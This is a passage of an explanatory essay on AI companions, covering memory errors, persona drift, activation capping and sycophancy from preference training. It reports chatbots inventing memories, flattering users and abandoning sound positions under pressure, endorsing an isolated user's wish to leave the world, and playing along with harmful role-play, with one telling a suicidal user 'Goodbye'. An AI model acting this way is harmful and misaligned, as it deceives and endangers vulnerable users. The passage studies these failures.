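In the test conversations, the AI also made false remarks about the user that the user neither confirmed nor denied. MemOS ignored only 45% of these, whereas Memobase, which saved the fewest true facts, ignored 81%. A company can reduce omissions by saving more, but then some of the companion's own mistakes are saved as memories too.

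Outdated facts persist because most software has no good way to identify which facts expire. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) describes a memory store in which three employers count as current and a dentist's appointment from six months ago still turns up in answers about upcoming plans. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 errors the researchers examined in a recommendation task.

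Memory can also make models more likely to invent things. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) asked models about plausible events that had never happened to the user. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance to the false memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 68 without memory software and between 22 and 27 with it. Having some real notes apparently made the model more likely to accept a false memory.

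Newer models also infer too much about people. Behnam and colleagues gave the full conversations to agents running Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and had them describe each user's personality and ways of thinking. For every hundred details that matched a reviewed record, the agents added 70 to 80 that weren't in it. Some of these may have been fair guesses, because a model drafted the record before people reviewed it.

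An AI judge may give a model credit for invented memories. Chen, Lu and colleagues had models hold emotional support conversations without access to the user's history, and GPT-4o rated the results. GPT-3.5 got 2.95 out of 5 for long-term memory, largely because it made up plausible experiences. These models are several generations old, so we can infer little about current companions from their scores, but high marks from an AI judge are weak evidence that a companion remembers anything.

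### What larger context windows have fixed

Some current models accept a million tokens or more, and a million tokens holds about 100 days of conversation at the illustration's rate of 10,000 tokens a day. In the cases that Behnam and colleagues studied, an 8,000-token window would have contained the required earlier message 11% of the time, and a 128,000-token window 45% of the time. A million tokens was enough for all ten relationships, the longest of which lasted 120 days. A company willing to pay for the computing can therefore keep every message in the window for the first few months, but five years at 10,000 tokens a day would need about 18 million tokens.

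A message in the context window can still have no effect on the reply. *MemTrace* (2026) reports that many wrong answers occurred when the relevant evidence was already available to the model. Old and new versions of a fact are mixed in with many irrelevant sessions, and the model has to work out which version is current. In the emotional support tests, a small Mistral model did worse with the complete history than with only the last 2,000 tokens. Larger and newer models handle long inputs better, but a bigger window doesn't show a model which details matter.

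One of Danisan's interviewees seems to have had this problem. They asked ChatGPT for a letter about a car accident, and it kept writing from the other driver's point of view, no matter how often they corrected it. Danisan recorded what users experienced as forgetting and didn't investigate the technical causes, but some of it probably involved information that was still in the context window.

### Accurate recall at a bad moment

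People often enjoy it when a companion brings up a small detail from an earlier conversation. In the user study in *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (2026), 17 participants commented on the agent's memory, and one was pleased that it remembered days later that they liked mangoes. But how a companion brings up the past also matters. An interviewee in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) praised a companion for asking whether the jasmine from last time had dried yet, which picked up a shared activity without announcing that the companion had remembered it. The scoring guide in *CompanionBench* (2026) gives its lowest mark both to companions that ignore the user's history and to those that keep reciting it with phrases like "you said on Tuesday".

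Models are poor at leaving out irrelevant personal facts. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a short list of facts about a user and then an unrelated request. The median model let irrelevant facts affect its response in 53% of the test cases. The researchers had searched for cases that make models fail, so this isn't the rate in everyday use. GPT-5.2 made this mistake least often, while Claude Opus 4.5 did best when the facts were useful, which suggests that ignoring irrelevant facts and using relevant ones are partly separate skills.

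Labels also affect how often models bring up past messages. When Behnam and colleagues labelled ten past messages "retrieved memories" instead of "earlier turns from this chat", models brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even where nothing called for it. Presumably the label prompts models to use the text. If so, companies could slightly reduce unwelcome recall just by changing the label.

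### How users cope

Danisan interviewed 12 frequent users of ChatGPT and Character.AI in the summer of 2025, and 11 described at least one time the chatbot forgot something. Most were annoyed or frustrated. Six reacted more strongly when the lost information was personal. One compared the experience to a sister forgetting their birthday, and another said it felt as though the chatbot wasn't listening.

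Few of these users gave up on the chatbot. One had spent at least 30 hours with a single Character.AI bot and relied on it heavily. This user corrects the bot with phrases such as "let me remind you" and talks to it as if to "a human with dementia." Another repeats their version of events until the bot accepts it, and abandons the bot if that fails. A ChatGPT user condenses old chats into bullet points and pastes them back in.

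These summaries are meant to save space in the context window, but they also take up some of it. The Character.AI user in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* had to type in a story summary every four messages when switching to another character's point of view, partly to remind the bot that it wasn't supposed to be nice to them. If each summary were 200 tokens and each message 100, summaries would take up a third of the conversation.

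Three of Danisan's 12 interviewees became more guarded after the chatbot forgot things, though two others were as open as before or more so. A companion that is told less has less to remember, so the next conversation may well feel more generic. The interviews probably understate how many people leave, because Danisan recruited frequent users, most of them through Reddit. Only two had started using a chatbot for company, and nine were on free plans, where forgetting is likely to be worse.

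### Memory that users can see and edit

Users can correct a bad note if the product shows it to them. Shuning Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. The interviewees wanted to review, edit, delete and sort what a chatbot had stored, and many only partly understood how its memory worked. A Character.AI user quoted by Danisan said the app's memory section and pinned messages had been "great helps".

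It makes sense to involve the user because automatic checks are unreliable. Liu and Zhao had three models decide which notes to accept, and they accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and method. A user would immediately recognize an error about her own life, such as a note saying her father is dead when he is ill.

But she won't read everything. In the *HaluMem* tests, MemOS wrote about 3,600 notes per user. The list also wouldn't show her which notes the software will fetch. A short page of pinned facts is more practical. It would deal with distorted and outdated notes about the things she cares about most, but not with the other notes.

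### Admitting uncertainty

When a companion doesn't remember something, it can say so instead of making up a memory. The emotional support tests included questions that couldn't be answered from the user's history, so the right response was to decline. GPT-4o scored 1.67 out of 2 on these when it worked from the recent conversation, but only 1.30 when software also fetched past sessions. Chen, Lu and colleagues suspect that the extra material made it overconfident. A company that adds memory should check that the companion still admits what it doesn't know.

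A harder problem is that the model often can't tell it is missing context. "Someone put the cricket on and I had to leave the room" makes sense even if the model has forgotten about the father. Behnam and colleagues tested whether a model could detect which messages depended on earlier conversations. It caught 6 out of 40 and raised 40 false alarms. Mara can't admit she has forgotten something if the message gives no hint of it, but she could ask why the cricket was so hard to bear.

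Being honest about forgetting also doesn't remove the hurt. A user who has talked about her father's death for weeks may be almost as upset by "I don't have any record of that" as by "How's your dad?", though the admission at least avoids inventing details about his funeral. In Ammari and colleagues' logs, corrected errors were associated with heavier use, so users will probably take an admission better if the companion then asks for the missing fact and saves it.

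### Rules for emotionally important facts

Some memory software drops notes that it hasn't used recently. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* uses a formula based on Hermann Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century work on human forgetting:

*R* = *e*^(−*t*/*S*)

Here *R* is the retention score, *t* is the number of days since the software last used the note, and *S* is the note's strength, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each use. Suppose the software deletes any note that scores below 0.05. A note it has never used reaches that point after three days. A note it has used nine times has a strength of 10 and lasts 30 days. The software would keep a note about the user's favourite television series, which comes up every other day, but delete one about her father's death, which she mentioned once and can't bear to discuss.

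The obvious remedy, which *Fortunate Recall* proposes, is to decide how long to keep a fact by what kind of fact it is. An appointment should expire after its date and a new employer should replace the old one, but a death or a serious diagnosis should stay until the user removes it. The software could also include a small set of these lasting facts in every input, instead of retrieving them only when a message matches. Fifty facts of 20 tokens each would take up 1,000 tokens, about 3% of the window in the illustration. Mara's input would then have included the father's death when the user mentioned the cricket.

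Putting a fixed list of facts in every conversation also produced the intrusions in *PersistBench*, so a companion that always has the death in its input needs a rule about when to mention it. *Before Bringing It Up* proposes a program called Reconsider, which puts each memory through five checks in order before the companion uses it. Passing the others doesn't make up for failing one. Hu and colleagues found that simpler filters removed only some of the overuse and often made useful personalisation worse.

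The best option at present seems to be a short list of lasting facts that the user can edit and that the companion uses mostly to adjust its tone. None of these studies tested that combination, but it is cheap and would prevent the failures that seem to hurt users most.

### The privacy cost of remembering more

The facts users most want a companion to remember are often the ones that would do the most harm if they leaked. One of Danisan's interviewees never gives a chatbot their real name, and another worried that someone might use the information against them. A third didn't care, since the chatbot "already knows perhaps where I live."

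Users may also want a companion to help with a problem now and keep nothing afterwards. *What should AI forget?* (2026) describes someone who is hurt that their partner keeps cancelling plans and asks how to raise it without sounding accusatory. A companion that stored this might bring it up long after the couple had settled it. The company would also have a record of the partner's behaviour, which the partner never agreed to.

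*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) shows that after a user deletes a message, its information survives in the chatbot's later replies and in summaries of the conversation. If the user deletes "Dad died this morning," the chatbot's condolences are still there. Deleting the whole conversation would remove more of the information, but also everything else from that day. A delete button that works has to trace every note and reply that depended on the original message.

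Removing names doesn't make a record like this anonymous either. Behnam and colleagues replaced names and had a model rewrite every message before they published the ten relationships, but they warn that people may still be recognisable from their messages. All ten had consented to the release. Running the companion on the user's own phone or computer would keep the record from the company, but such devices generally need smaller models, which tend to use a long history less well.

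## Why a companion's character shifts during long conversations

A companion can remember everything a user has told it and still act out of character. A character who was blunt on Monday may offer a numbered list of coping strategies on Thursday, even though its instructions haven't changed. Researchers call this persona drift. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 22% of the discussions about models mentioned personality drift within a single model version. Some of these users may have been reacting to an unannounced change by the company, but drift also appears in experiments where only the conversation changes.

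A companion can seem like a different person to users when its way of talking changes. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of romantic relationships with chatbots, describes such a change as effectively replacing the partner's personality.

### How a model produces a character

A language model first learns to continue text of every kind, including novels, interviews and forum arguments. To do this well, it has to predict what different characters would say, so it learns to imitate many of them. Further training teaches it to play one character by default, the helpful assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports the view that this assistant is an underspecified fictional character, and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training.

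Persona instructions ask the model to play someone else, and they leave gaps too. "Retired ship's cook, warm and blunt" doesn't cover how Mara, the invented companion from earlier, behaves when a user has a panic attack or needs help with a tax return. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) write the process as a formula:

*r*ₜ = *f*(*p*, *h*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ)

Here *r*ₜ is the reply in round *t*, *p* is the persona instructions, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the conversation up to that point and *u*ₜ is the user's latest message. The function *f* is the model, including everything it learned in training. Both *f* and *p* stay the same during a conversation, so apart from chance variation, a change of character has to come from the user's latest message or the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own replies.

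### How a conversation outweighs the description

Suppose a user tells Mara, a companion written as a ship's cook, that the landlord has put the rent up again, and Mara replies, "Thieving sod. Have you eaten?" The user asks for help with a letter to the landlord. A formal letter shouldn't sound like a ship's cook, so the model writes it in plain business English and adds one line from Mara at the end. Next the user asks for a monthly budget and gets a table. When the user asks about cheaper neighbourhoods, the model answers in bullet points, with no trace of Mara. Eighty messages into the conversation, the user writes, "I'm so tired of all this," and the model replies in the same impersonal style, "I'm sorry you're feeling overwhelmed. Here are some things that might help."

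No single step was unreasonable. The persona instructions were still in the input when the model wrote that last reply, but so were dozens of messages in which "Mara" had written like an office assistant, which made another reply in that style likely. If the instructions take up 2,000 tokens and each message 100, as in the earlier illustration, the instructions make up two-thirds of the input after ten messages, a fifth after 80, and about 6% when the 32,000-token window is full. A text's share of the input isn't the same as its influence, but messages in the office-assistant style accumulate while the instructions stay the same length.

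Small flaws spread in the same way. *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, an account of role-play training by MiniMax, which makes the companion apps Talkie and Xingye, says that repetition and formatting glitches lead to more of the same, because the model copies what is already in the conversation.

Drift is hard to catch because each reply can fit the ones before it. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that in open-ended conversation, a small Llama model's lines were consistent with everything the character had already said 99% of the time but matched the persona description only 62% of the time. A language model did the scoring, and the other models tested matched their descriptions better than this Llama did. Still, software that only looks for contradictions between replies would have found almost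 nothing wrong.

### Experiments on drift

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other under different instructions, such as replying in French or replying with lots of joy. For each round, the researchers swapped in a test question, and a short program scored whether the answer still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its instruction within eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

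The researchers suspected that the drift came from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention on the instructions stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. This shows that drift and falling attention occur together, but not that one causes the other.

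These models are now very old, but newer ones have the same problem. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven newer models play eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews about the character's life, and others were ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread. The models gradually slipped out of character in both, and more so with ordinary requests. Running out of context window can't explain this, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's longest dialogue used 87,000 tokens of a million-token window.

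As the dialogues went on, the characters' replies became more like the default assistant's. The researchers counted word patterns that distinguished the characters' replies from the default ones, and found 41% fewer after the full dialogues than at the start. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test, had models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54 without seeing the persona instructions. With no intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 in the first four of 28 messages to 7.6 in the last four. Some of the drop may have occurred because later topics gave the student fewer chances to seem distracted. But the score fell much less when the researchers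 corrected the model during the conversation, so the topics can't explain all of it.

Drift also varies a lot between models. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models partway through long coding sessions and found average drift from −0.15 to +0.83 points, on a scale where 3 points separate a fully assistant-like reply from a fully drifted one. Coding is very different from companionship, but a company choosing a model for a companion could run the same kind of test.

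### How researchers find a trait inside a model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a consistent difference between the activations that go with one kind of reply and those that go with another. That difference is a direction, like "three steps east and four north" on a map, but with thousands of coordinates instead of two.

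In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to single traits such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the method. The researchers describe a trait in ordinary language, collect replies that show it and replies that don't, average the activations in each group, and subtract the second average from the first. A monitoring program can then check how strongly a new reply's activations point in that direction. Adding a multiple of the vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it, without retraining.

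Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and generated 1,200 replies for each role. They discarded replies that didn't stay in the role, averaged the activations for each role, and then averaged the roles together. They subtracted this overall average from the average for the model's default replies. The result is the assistant axis, a direction that runs from role-play towards the default assistant.

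Suppose each reply has just two activations, with invented values. The default assistant averages (7, 4), and all the roles together average (3, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 3), which has a length of 5. Dividing by 5 gives a direction *v* of (0.8, 0.6), which has a length of 1. A reply's score on this axis is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in *v*. The default assistant scores 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 8, and the average role scores 3. If a later reply has activations of (4, 3), it scores 5, so the model has moved more than halfway from the assistant towards the roles.

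Lu and colleagues tracked this score through simulated conversations, 100 for each type of conversation, in which another model played the user. Coding and writing help kept the models close to the assistant. Therapy-like conversations, and philosophical ones about whether AI is conscious, moved them far from it. In one case, a simulated user was growing attached to Llama 3.3 70B. The model at first described its role as providing assistance, but later wrote, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before", and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

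This seems to contradict the finding that characters fade into the assistant. The results probably differ because the two experiments had different kinds of user. In Lu and colleagues' data, the content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Practical requests move replies toward the assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's inner life move them away from it. When Qwen, another of the models, was playing a criminal information broker, enough ordinary requests for explanations brought it back into the assistant's range.

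Companion users probably see drift in both directions. Mara becomes blander when someone asks her for budgets and letters, while a general assistant may become more intense than the company intended when someone confides in it late at night. The second kind of drift is more dangerous, and a user who wants closeness may not see it as a fault.

### When the software imitates the user

Some drift is deliberate. Friends tend to pick up each other's ways of speaking, so a designer might reasonably expect people to like a companion that does the same. *The Adaptation Paradox* compared this automatic imitation with letting users create part of the companion. In the experiment, 162 US adults chatted for ten minutes with a companion that ran on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model.

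For half of the participants, the companion kept one style, "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal." For the other half, a program analysed small words, such as pronouns and prepositions, in the user's last five messages before every reply and gave the model instructions for adjusting its tone. Participants didn't know which version they had. Separately, a third of all participants had no avatar for the companion, a third picked an animal from a gallery, and a third described an avatar for an image model to draw.

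On a five-point scale, people rated the fixed style as more adaptive than the style that adapted by imitation, at 4.14 against 3.74. They also found the fixed style more satisfying, personal and humanlike. Trust, rapport, engagement and social presence didn't differ significantly between the two styles.

Brandt and Wang suggest that the adaptive companion seemed incoherent. If a user sends Mara a few curt messages from work and a long, chatty one in the evening, an adaptive Mara will go from curt to gushing. Because people don't usually notice their own pronouns and prepositions, the user sees Mara's mood change for no apparent reason. Brandt and Wang recommend limiting how far the companion's style can shift and spreading any adjustment over several messages.

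The study didn't test this explanation, and there are others. The adaptive companion's match to users' style held up better as the chat went on, but on average it was no closer than the fixed companion's, so users may have had little adaptation to notice. Constantly changing instructions may also have made a small model write worse.

People who designed their own avatar reported more rapport than people who picked one from a gallery (3.96 against 3.53). But neither group differed significantly from people with no avatar, so choosing from a gallery may have lowered rapport as much as designing an avatar raised it.

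All these effects are small. The avatar condition explained about 4% of the variation in rapport, and the style condition about 3.5% of the variation in satisfaction. The experiment measured seven main outcomes, and none of the differences on them would remain significant under a strict correction for seven tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007. The finding about perceived adaptiveness is stronger (*p* = 0.003), enough to cast doubt on covert imitation as a way to make a companion feel personal.

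### Repeating the instructions

If a growing conversation outweighs the persona instructions, the obvious remedy is to repeat them. Leins and colleagues tested this in their ADHD experiment by giving some models a two-sentence reminder to stick to the persona and others the whole persona description again. In a third method, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with the first four messages and wrote a short correction about whatever had changed. Each method added its text to the input for one reply only, and the conversation partner never saw it.

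| Intervention | Symptom score at the start | Symptom score at the end | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Scheduled reminder | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Scheduled repeat of the full persona | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Specific correction when drift appears | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages cover only the decline after the eighth message. Every group had already declined by then, so a method that removed 87% of the later decline still ended well below its starting level. Reminders or repeats triggered by drift worked no better overall than scheduled ones.

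The effect of repeating the full persona wore off quickly. The score rose slightly across stretches with a repeat and fell by about five points across stretches without one, although that drop includes the steep fall at the start. Reminders made no significant difference when the student's symptoms were only moderate. This matters for companions because many have fairly subtle personalities.

Specific correction looks like the best option for a company that can't alter the model itself. In the earlier illustration, each repetition of the 2,000-token persona takes up 6% of the window, whereas a correction takes up only a few sentences. But the monitor adds cost, and in this experiment it relied on ratings from four models. It also uses the first few messages as the standard. If Mara starts out too harsh and the user gradually coaxes out a gentler version, the monitor would undo that change.

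Li and colleagues tried a more direct approach, increasing the model's attention to its instructions. Their method changes the instructions' share of attention from *π* to *π*ᵏ, where *k* lies between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32%. Lowering *k* made the model follow its instructions more closely but do worse on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the instructions had the same trade-off.

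### Training on long role-play

A company that trains its own model can reward it for staying in character. Abdulhai and colleagues generated conversations in which models played a patient, a student or a social chat partner. They had another model score each line for consistency with the persona, and used the scores as rewards in further training. Consistency rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation and by 37.6% in the patient role, and it stayed high in longer conversations. Before this training, the simulated patients tended to recover from depression after a few kind words.

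To build its training dialogues, MiniMax has models play both the character and the user. At regular intervals another model reviews the latest stretch and rewrites it to remove contradictions and drift before the dialogue continues. In the company's own 100-turn tests, most models got worse after turn 20 and wrote longer and longer replies, while its own model held up better and ranked first overall. MiniMax designed the test and calibrated the judge to its own standards, so an outside comparison would be more convincing.

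Training can also make characters more alike. MiniMax found too many "Domineering CEOs" among the characters it used to generate training dialogues, which would have biased the model towards aggressive personalities. It now samples personalities and relationships more evenly. A similar imbalance may be one reason why the shy friend a Xingye user created turned flirtatious, though the user's interview can't establish the cause.

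Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with rewarding consistency. People change their minds and adapt to circumstances, and a model may lose reward for doing the same. MiniMax tries to allow for this by penalising only changes that the story hasn't prepared for. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a later stage of training that uses feedback from the company's products. This feedback may teach the model which changes users accept, but it could also teach it to flatter them.

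### Limiting drift inside the model

Lu and colleagues used the assistant axis to hold a model in place, a method they call activation capping. While the model writes, the software checks the activations' score on the axis and corrects it if it falls below a minimum:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the activations, *h*·*v* is their score on the axis and *τ* is the minimum score. The drifting reply from the earlier example has activations of (4, 3) and a score of 5. If the minimum is 8, the assistant's usual score, the shortfall is 3, so the software adds 3 × (0.8, 0.6). The activations become (6.4, 4.8), which score 8. If the score is already 8 or more, the software changes nothing. The researchers did this in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

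Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use a role to get around a model's safety training, without hurting performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers also applied capping to replays of some of the worst conversations. Qwen had originally told an isolated user "I will be with you forever". With capping, it still offered support but suggested contact with other people. The replays covered a handful of cases with simulated users, and none of the models was among the most capable at the time.

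Capping is a promising safeguard for a general assistant that people confide in. It suits Mara much less, because it moves the model towards the default assistant, and Mara is meant to be a different character. The assistant axis closely matches the main line of variation between characters, and in one of the three models "romantic" was among the five roles furthest towards the role-play end of that line. None of the four performance tests measured role-play, so capping might make a romantic companion safer but much duller. In principle a company could find a direction for Mara and keep the model close to that instead, but Lu and colleagues didn't try this. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a small company renting a model from a larger one usually doesn't have.

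### Letting users set the traits

Users could also choose their companion's personality. The textbook's account of persona vectors includes later work that combined vectors for several personality traits, with one vector for each end of a trait such as extraversion. An app could let users adjust these vectors with sliders, so someone who finds Mara too talkative could make her less so without rewriting her whole description.

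*Mikasa* (2026), a paper about a companion with a fixed character, argues against treating personality as adjustable, because users can't form stable expectations of a companion that adapts to whatever they type, and are left to keep its character coherent themselves. This is a good objection to silent, automatic adaptation, but it is less persuasive against a setting that users change on purpose, because they know why the companion is different afterwards. The Xingye user objected that only she should have the right to change her friend's personality, so she would presumably have welcomed such a setting.

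The evidence for letting users set a companion's personality with sliders is thin. *The Adaptation Paradox* let people design a picture, not a personality, and only for ten minutes. A slider also sets only where a character starts and doesn't by itself stop it from drifting. Some users will choose traits that are bad for them, such as a partner's jealousy of their friends.

### When the stable character is a harmful one

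All these methods except capping keep a character close to its description or starting point, whatever that is. If the character that told a user not to wear her dress was following its instructions, a more stable persona would have made it more consistently controlling.

Drift can even make a character safer. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models playing a character were at first more willing than the default assistant to answer harmful requests, but became less willing as the character faded. At the start of a dialogue, Gemma 3 playing the vampire Lestat answered a question about hurting someone, but it refused the same question after 102 rounds. Preventing the drift would probably preserve Lestat's willingness to answer such questions along with his voice.

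A character's distance from the assistant persona doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. A company therefore has to test how a character treats a lonely or suicidal user before making that character permanent. It also needs to let the character drop its usual manner when someone is in danger.

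## How training for approval produces flattery and pressure to stay

A companion can stay in character for months and still tell its user whatever they want to hear. People who think of a companion as a friend expect it to care what happens to them and to have its own views. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) note in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that Replika's website calls the app "the AI companion who cares" and adds "Always on your side". These promises can conflict, because a friend who cares about you will sometimes side with someone else.

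Companies tend to measure engagement rather than care. Microsoft judges Xiaoice by the number of conversational turns per session, which according to Smith and colleagues rose from five in the first version to 23 in the sixth. Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which benefit from longer use. Care and engagement often go together, since people return to a companion that helps them. When they don't, training favors whichever one the company measures.

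### The mathematics of preference training

Suppose a user tells Mara, the invented ship's cook, "I announced my sister's pregnancy at a family dinner, and now she's stopped speaking to me. She's overreacting, isn't she?" The model could agree and write, "She is. You were happy for her." Or it could write, "It was her news, love. Ring her and say sorry."

The rating model used in preference training gives each reply a score, *r*, and the gap between two scores predicts which reply raters will choose. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

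P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time, the odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the gap between the scores is ln 1.5, about 0.41.

The company then trains the companion's model to write replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible trade-off between the two is

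π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

Here π₀(*y*) is the original model's probability of writing reply *y*, π(*y*) is the tuned model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing the formula for the agreeing reply by the formula for the other one gives

π(*a*)/π(*b*) = π₀(*a*)/π₀(*b*) × exp((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))/β)

With β = 0.1, the last factor is exp(ln 1.5 ÷ 0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The raters' preference is mild, but if the original model chose the agreeing reply 10% of the time, the tuned model would choose it about 87% of the time. With a much stronger penalty, β = 1, the share would rise only to 14%.

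The 58-fold increase shows how tuning can magnify a preference, but it doesn't predict how any real product behaves, because training usually stops short of the best trade-off and combines several scores. The formula also can't distinguish a group in which everyone slightly prefers agreement from one in which 60% always want it and 40% never do. And it covers only what raters think when they read the reply, not whether the user ever rings her sister.

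People seem to like advice that leaves their quarrels unresolved. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model higher for quality and trust than a non-sycophantic one, and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict they had discussed with it. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

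### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT‑4o, which it later withdrew. The company released an update to the model over 24 and 25 April 2025. At the time, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

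A second, more detailed account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several adjustments that had each looked like an improvement on its own, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

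A small shift in weights can do this. Suppose Mara's agreeing reply scores 0.3 below the honest one on the main signal but 0.41 above it on the thumbs ratings. If the thumbs ratings count for a fifth of the total, the agreeing reply is about 0.16 behind overall, and with β = 0.1 its odds fall to a fifth of what they were. If they count for half, it is about 0.05 ahead and its odds rise by about 70%. These numbers are invented, and in its account OpenAI doesn't say how much each change contributed.

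OpenAI's tests before release missed the update's sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but none of the company's release evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the evaluation and trial results were good. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same kind of approval that had distorted the training.

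By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's personality block a release even when the metrics look good. It also admitted it hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle.

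### How often current models give in

Sycophancy is still common in much newer models. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight of them in conversations where another model played a user who pushes for a particular answer. In one of their examples, a team lead suspects, without evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help writing a complaint. The tested model wrote five replies in each conversation. A judge model then scored the conversation separately for sycophancy and for how well the replies acknowledged what the user had shared.

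Under an ordinary system prompt, the share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. Five of the eight models failed in roughly half of the conversations or more. About a third of the failures were severe, meaning they changed the reply's recommendation or persisted after the user pushed back. The most common failure was abandoning a sound position because the user insisted, without offering new evidence.

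These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and kept whichever caused failures in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the models they tested. But two findings suggest that companionship is a hard case. Failures were most frequent in conversations about family and friends, and least frequent in those about science and technology. Also, 94% of failures came after the first reply, and people who talk to a companion every day give it many more chances to yield.

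### Emotional mimicry

A companion can also agree with its user in tone. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 30,000 screenshots of companion chats that people posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, mostly from apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai. A program scored every message from 0 to 1 for each of eight emotions, and the researchers compared each user's messages with the chatbot's replies.

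The replies followed the user's mood. For every 0.1 increase in joy in a user's message, joy in the reply rose by about 0.03, while the same increase in anger raised anger in the reply by about 0.01. Overall, the chatbots' messages contained less anger and disgust than the users' messages and more joy, optimism and sadness. Users' and chatbots' emotions also matched more closely over the course of real conversations than when users and chatbots were paired at random.

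Chu and colleagues conclude that chatbots amplify users' emotions, which goes further than their evidence. They found that after a user's burst of anger, the chatbot's reply was angrier than its average, but they did not find that it was angrier than the user. They also attribute the mimicry to preference training without comparing models before and after it. Some matching would occur even without that training, since two messages about a funeral will both contain sad words.

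More worryingly, by the researchers' count, chatbots played along with 60% to 70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones. Many of these users were role-playing and wanted the chatbot to play along, and the labels from the model that sorted the replies matched those of human annotators only 61% of the time. But one chatbot replied "Goodbye" to a user who wrote that they would try to end their life that night.

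People tend to post their strange chats, so none of these percentages describes ordinary use. The models are also several generations old. The study still helps separate two things that users may experience as care. A reply that matches a user's mood can make her feel understood, but if she is furious with her sister, she may need a friend who is calmer than she is.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

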